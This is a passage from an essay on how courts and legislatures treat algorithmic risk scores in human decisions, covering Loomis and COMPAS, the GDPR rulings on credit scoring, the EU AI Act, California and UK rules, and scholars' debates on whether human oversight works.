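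The court expected judges to depart from the score when appropriate, as corrections staff do. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections predicts that staff will disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances "to which the assessment is not sensitive". To apply that guidance, an official has to know what those circumstances are, and the list of questions only partly shows this. The court also said that staff should disregard scores that are inconsistent with other factors. A judge who disregards every score that conflicts with her view and cites every score that agrees with it gives the tool no weight, although anyone reading her reasons would think it had influenced her.

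The justices hoped that the warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give the score. They give a judge reason to be careful, but she can't use them to correct a score. Even if she knows that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders, she has no way to work out whether a particular defendant's 8 should be a 6. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief when, she wrote, it "needed all the help it could get." A trial judge with a full calendar is unlikely to learn more about the tool than the justices did.

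### When an advisory score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. People must still have safeguards under these exceptions, which for contracts and consent include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

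In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it much harder for companies to avoid these requirements by having an employee make the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

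The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) holds that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a score, that the credit agency SCHUFA calculated this one automatically, and that it significantly affected the applicant. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally doesn't have the information.

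The judgment therefore depends on how lenders actually use a score, whatever their procedures say. The bank's scheme was officially advisory, but a bad score nearly always led to a refusal. The German court's finding does not cover what happened to applicants with good scores. If the bank still examined those applications and refused some, it in effect required both a good score and an employee's approval for a loan.

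The CJEU did not say how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores would presumably qualify, but it's less clear that one that refuses 60 would. As with VioGén, agreement with the score doesn't prove that the score influenced the decision, so a lender that denied drawing strongly on it would need a record of what its staff thought before they saw the score.

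It is also unclear how Article 22 applies to some other schemes. If a formula averages an employee's rating with a score, a person has contributed to the result, but nobody has decided the case. If the tool decides some cases and passes the rest to a person, only the cases it decides look solely automated. The right to human intervention doesn't specify how to combine the two assessments either. It resembles referral to a third reader, except that the applicant's objection triggers the review, rather than a disagreement between two assessments.

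### Who receives the explanation

Under the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had given her neither the information nor a sufficient reason for being unable to provide it.

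The customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the requirement that the explanation be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". A company can't comply by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see.

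Loomis would have had a stronger case under this rule, because Northpointe could not have settled the matter by claiming secrecy. The rule also addresses inscrutability, since a formula that people can't follow doesn't count as an explanation. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company can work this out even for an inscrutable model by rerunning it with different inputs.

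However, this right belongs to the person whom the score describes, not to the bank employee or judge who has to weigh it. Suppose an applicant learns after a refusal that a debt she has already repaid lowered her score. She can take proof of payment to the bank and ask it to reconsider. That may correct her case, but too late to help the employee who first weighed the score, and most applicants will never ask.

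### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, focuses more on the adjudicator. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit, employment and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

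An adjudicator needs these abilities for an advisory scheme, but she can have them and still not know when to override. The duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

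Article 14 of the EU AI Act prescribes the scheme for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though other laws can waive this for police and border authorities. The second person adds less protection if both are looking at the same blurred photograph, because they may make the same mistake.

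Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring an organisation to disclose its combination scheme, because the organisation can hardly describe a score's role without saying whether the score was binding, advisory or one input to a formula. If each official uses the score as she sees fit, the person affected will learn from an honest explanation that there was no scheme.

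### Newer rules that fix part of a scheme

Some legislatures have been more specific about who must make a particular decision. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone rules out dismissing workers solely because a score crosses a fixed threshold. Like Article 22, it does not specify how much the score may influence a manager, or whether she must form her own view first.

Health insurance laws often restrict denials more than approvals. Under a California law passed in 2024, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, but the law does not require this for approvals. An insurer could therefore let a tool approve claims and send the rest to clinicians, so that a claim is refused only if the tool does not approve it and a clinician also decides against it. Requiring both to agree on a refusal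 allows more unnecessary treatment but reduces wrongful refusals. It would prevent what *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) calls "mass claims rejection", in which a program rejects new claims without human review because they resemble claims an insurer refused before. But if clinicians see the tool's recommendations first and have a minute for each claim, they may agree with nearly all of them.

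In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. If an official simply approves whatever the tool recommends, that would not count as meaningful involvement. Organisations can usually still make solely automated decisions, but they must inform the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act's main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

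"Meaningful" works like a legal standard, which takes judgement to apply, while the tool it governs works like a rule. It could refer to the time an official spends, her authority to disagree, how often she does so, or whether she improves the decisions. These criteria can conflict. An official might study each file for an hour and override one recommendation in five, yet make the decisions worse.

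| Rule | Closest scheme | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Advisory, with other reasons sufficient to support the sentence | How much the score may count in a close case |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Excludes a binding score, with exceptions | How strongly people may draw on a score |
| AI Act, in general | Advisory, with power to override | When to override |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Tool and two people must agree | How the reviewers reach their views |
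| California, dismissals | Excludes a decision by the tool alone | The manager's weight on the score |
| California, insurance denials | Tool may approve; a clinician must decide denials | The clinician's weight on the recommendation |
| UK test | Advisory, with more than a token human role | What counts as meaningful |

### Do people have the abilities these laws assume?

Most of these rules assume that a person can recognise when a tool is wrong. Green, who co-ran the Mechanical Turk experiment on pretrial risk, argues that legislators have adopted this assumption without evidence. He says the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them. He finds that legislators invoke human rights and dignity when they call for oversight but rarely cite research showing that it protects either.

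His second criticism is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. If an agency can adopt a doubtful tool simply by having an official oversee it, the requirement gives the public a false sense of security and relieves the agency of having to show that the tool is fit for use. In Loomis, for example, the justices had conflicting studies of COMPAS's accuracy and no validation for Wisconsin, and responded by asking trial judges to use it with care. The vendor and the agency can also blame the official when something goes wrong.

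Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than a ban on algorithms or an end to human oversight. The agency would first have to justify in writing why the tool suits the decision, and give evidence that people can oversee the tool as proposed and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. A randomised trial of the whole scheme could supply much of the evidence for the first stage. Small agencies would struggle to run one, so under Green's proposal they might have to do without the tool or rely on trials run elsewhere.

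Some people do oversee tools well. Allegheny County's screeners were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had corrupted, and about a tenth of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did better than the algorithm. These exceptions don't justify requiring human oversight in general, because a statute that gives every judge the same discretion can't select the successful tenth. But they do suggest that legislators could require something narrower, such as checking that the records behind a score are correct. That is a more realistic task than judging whether a complex model weighed the records properly.

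Another reply is that removing people has a bad record too. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* describes an automated system in Michigan that accused more than 40,000 people of owing money for benefits and usually demanded about five times the original amount. Ninety-three percent of the accusations turned out to be wrong. A careful official might have noticed the errors in the first week. Green could answer that his first stage should have stopped the state from using such a system, with or without an official.

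The more fundamental reply is that human involvement has value beyond accuracy. According to *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, in all but trivial or routine cases people should be able to explain their case, be judged by a human, receive an explanation of the judgement and appeal against it. The chapter draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A judge who could one day be tried has reason to take the gravity of a sentence seriously. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that this "role-reversibility" has value even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

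Evidence about error rates can't refute that position, but the position restricts the choice of scheme. The chapter objects to having people merely gather data for machines with more authority, which seems to exclude a scheme that uses a human rating as one input to a model. It also gives little support to a judge who routinely adopts the score, because the defendant is then heard by someone who doesn't really decide.

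### A human decision or a good one?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq finds no justification for a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, and wider social harms. Some limits on machine decisions are technical, since a tool needs many similar cases with enough historical data. Huq thinks this requirement rules out machine decisions in many trials, but not in hiring, welfare, bail or sentencing.

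Huq also argues that the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it seems, because people design the tools. The dispute is better understood as being about when people take part than whether they do. A rulemaker who chooses the outcome variable and threshold greatly influences every case, even if no adjudicator ever changes a result.

His examples support both sides. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and returned to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. An Arkansas woman, however, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case supports a right to have a person check a doubtful result,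 which is a weaker right than having a person make every decision.

Huq proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court and use to raise concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. This right might have served Loomis better than the one he invoked. He could have pointed out that nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, which the court addressed by requiring a warning. But a judge given a well-calibrated score would still need to know how to use it. The theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that even two calibrated probabilities don't determine the right decision unless we also know how they are related. A right to a well-calibrated score would therefore need to come with a tested rule for using it.

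Cox challenges both camps by considering what she calls normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do and can remain even when all the facts are known. One camp demands human decisions for the sake of explanation, and wants an account that both justifies the decision and matches how the decision-maker reached it. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to normative uncertainty will often not provide such an account.

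An invented case shows why. A judge is 60 percent confident that the purpose of bail law favours release, and on that view release is better by 1 unit. She is 40 percent confident in another reading of the law, on which detention is better by 10 units. If she takes the stakes into account, she detains the defendant, since 0.4 × 10 = 4 is more than 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. In her written opinion, she will probably defend the second reading without mentioning that she thought it less likely to be correct. She has acted for good reasons and hidden no bias, but her explanation doesn't match her reasoning. Cox concludes that requiring the two to match gives no reason to prefer even a conscientious judge to a machine.

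Cox responds to the other camp, which promises "better" decisions, by pointing out that engineers usually have to give a machine an objective, and that when they are uncertain which is right, they usually just pick one. In the example, picking the more probable reading would release the defendant and ignore the much larger stakes on the other side. Picking one reading can also produce plainly bad choices. If two bail conditions are equally good on the chosen reading and one is much better on the other reading, a machine that follows only the chosen reading could select either, even though one is clearly the better choice.

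An engineer could build both readings into the objective, with weights of, say, 60 and 40 percent, but someone would still have to set those weights before seeing the cases. Cox accepts that machines might help with uncertainty about facts, which suggests dividing the criteria between the tool and the judge. The tool would estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court, and the judge would decide what that risk justifies.
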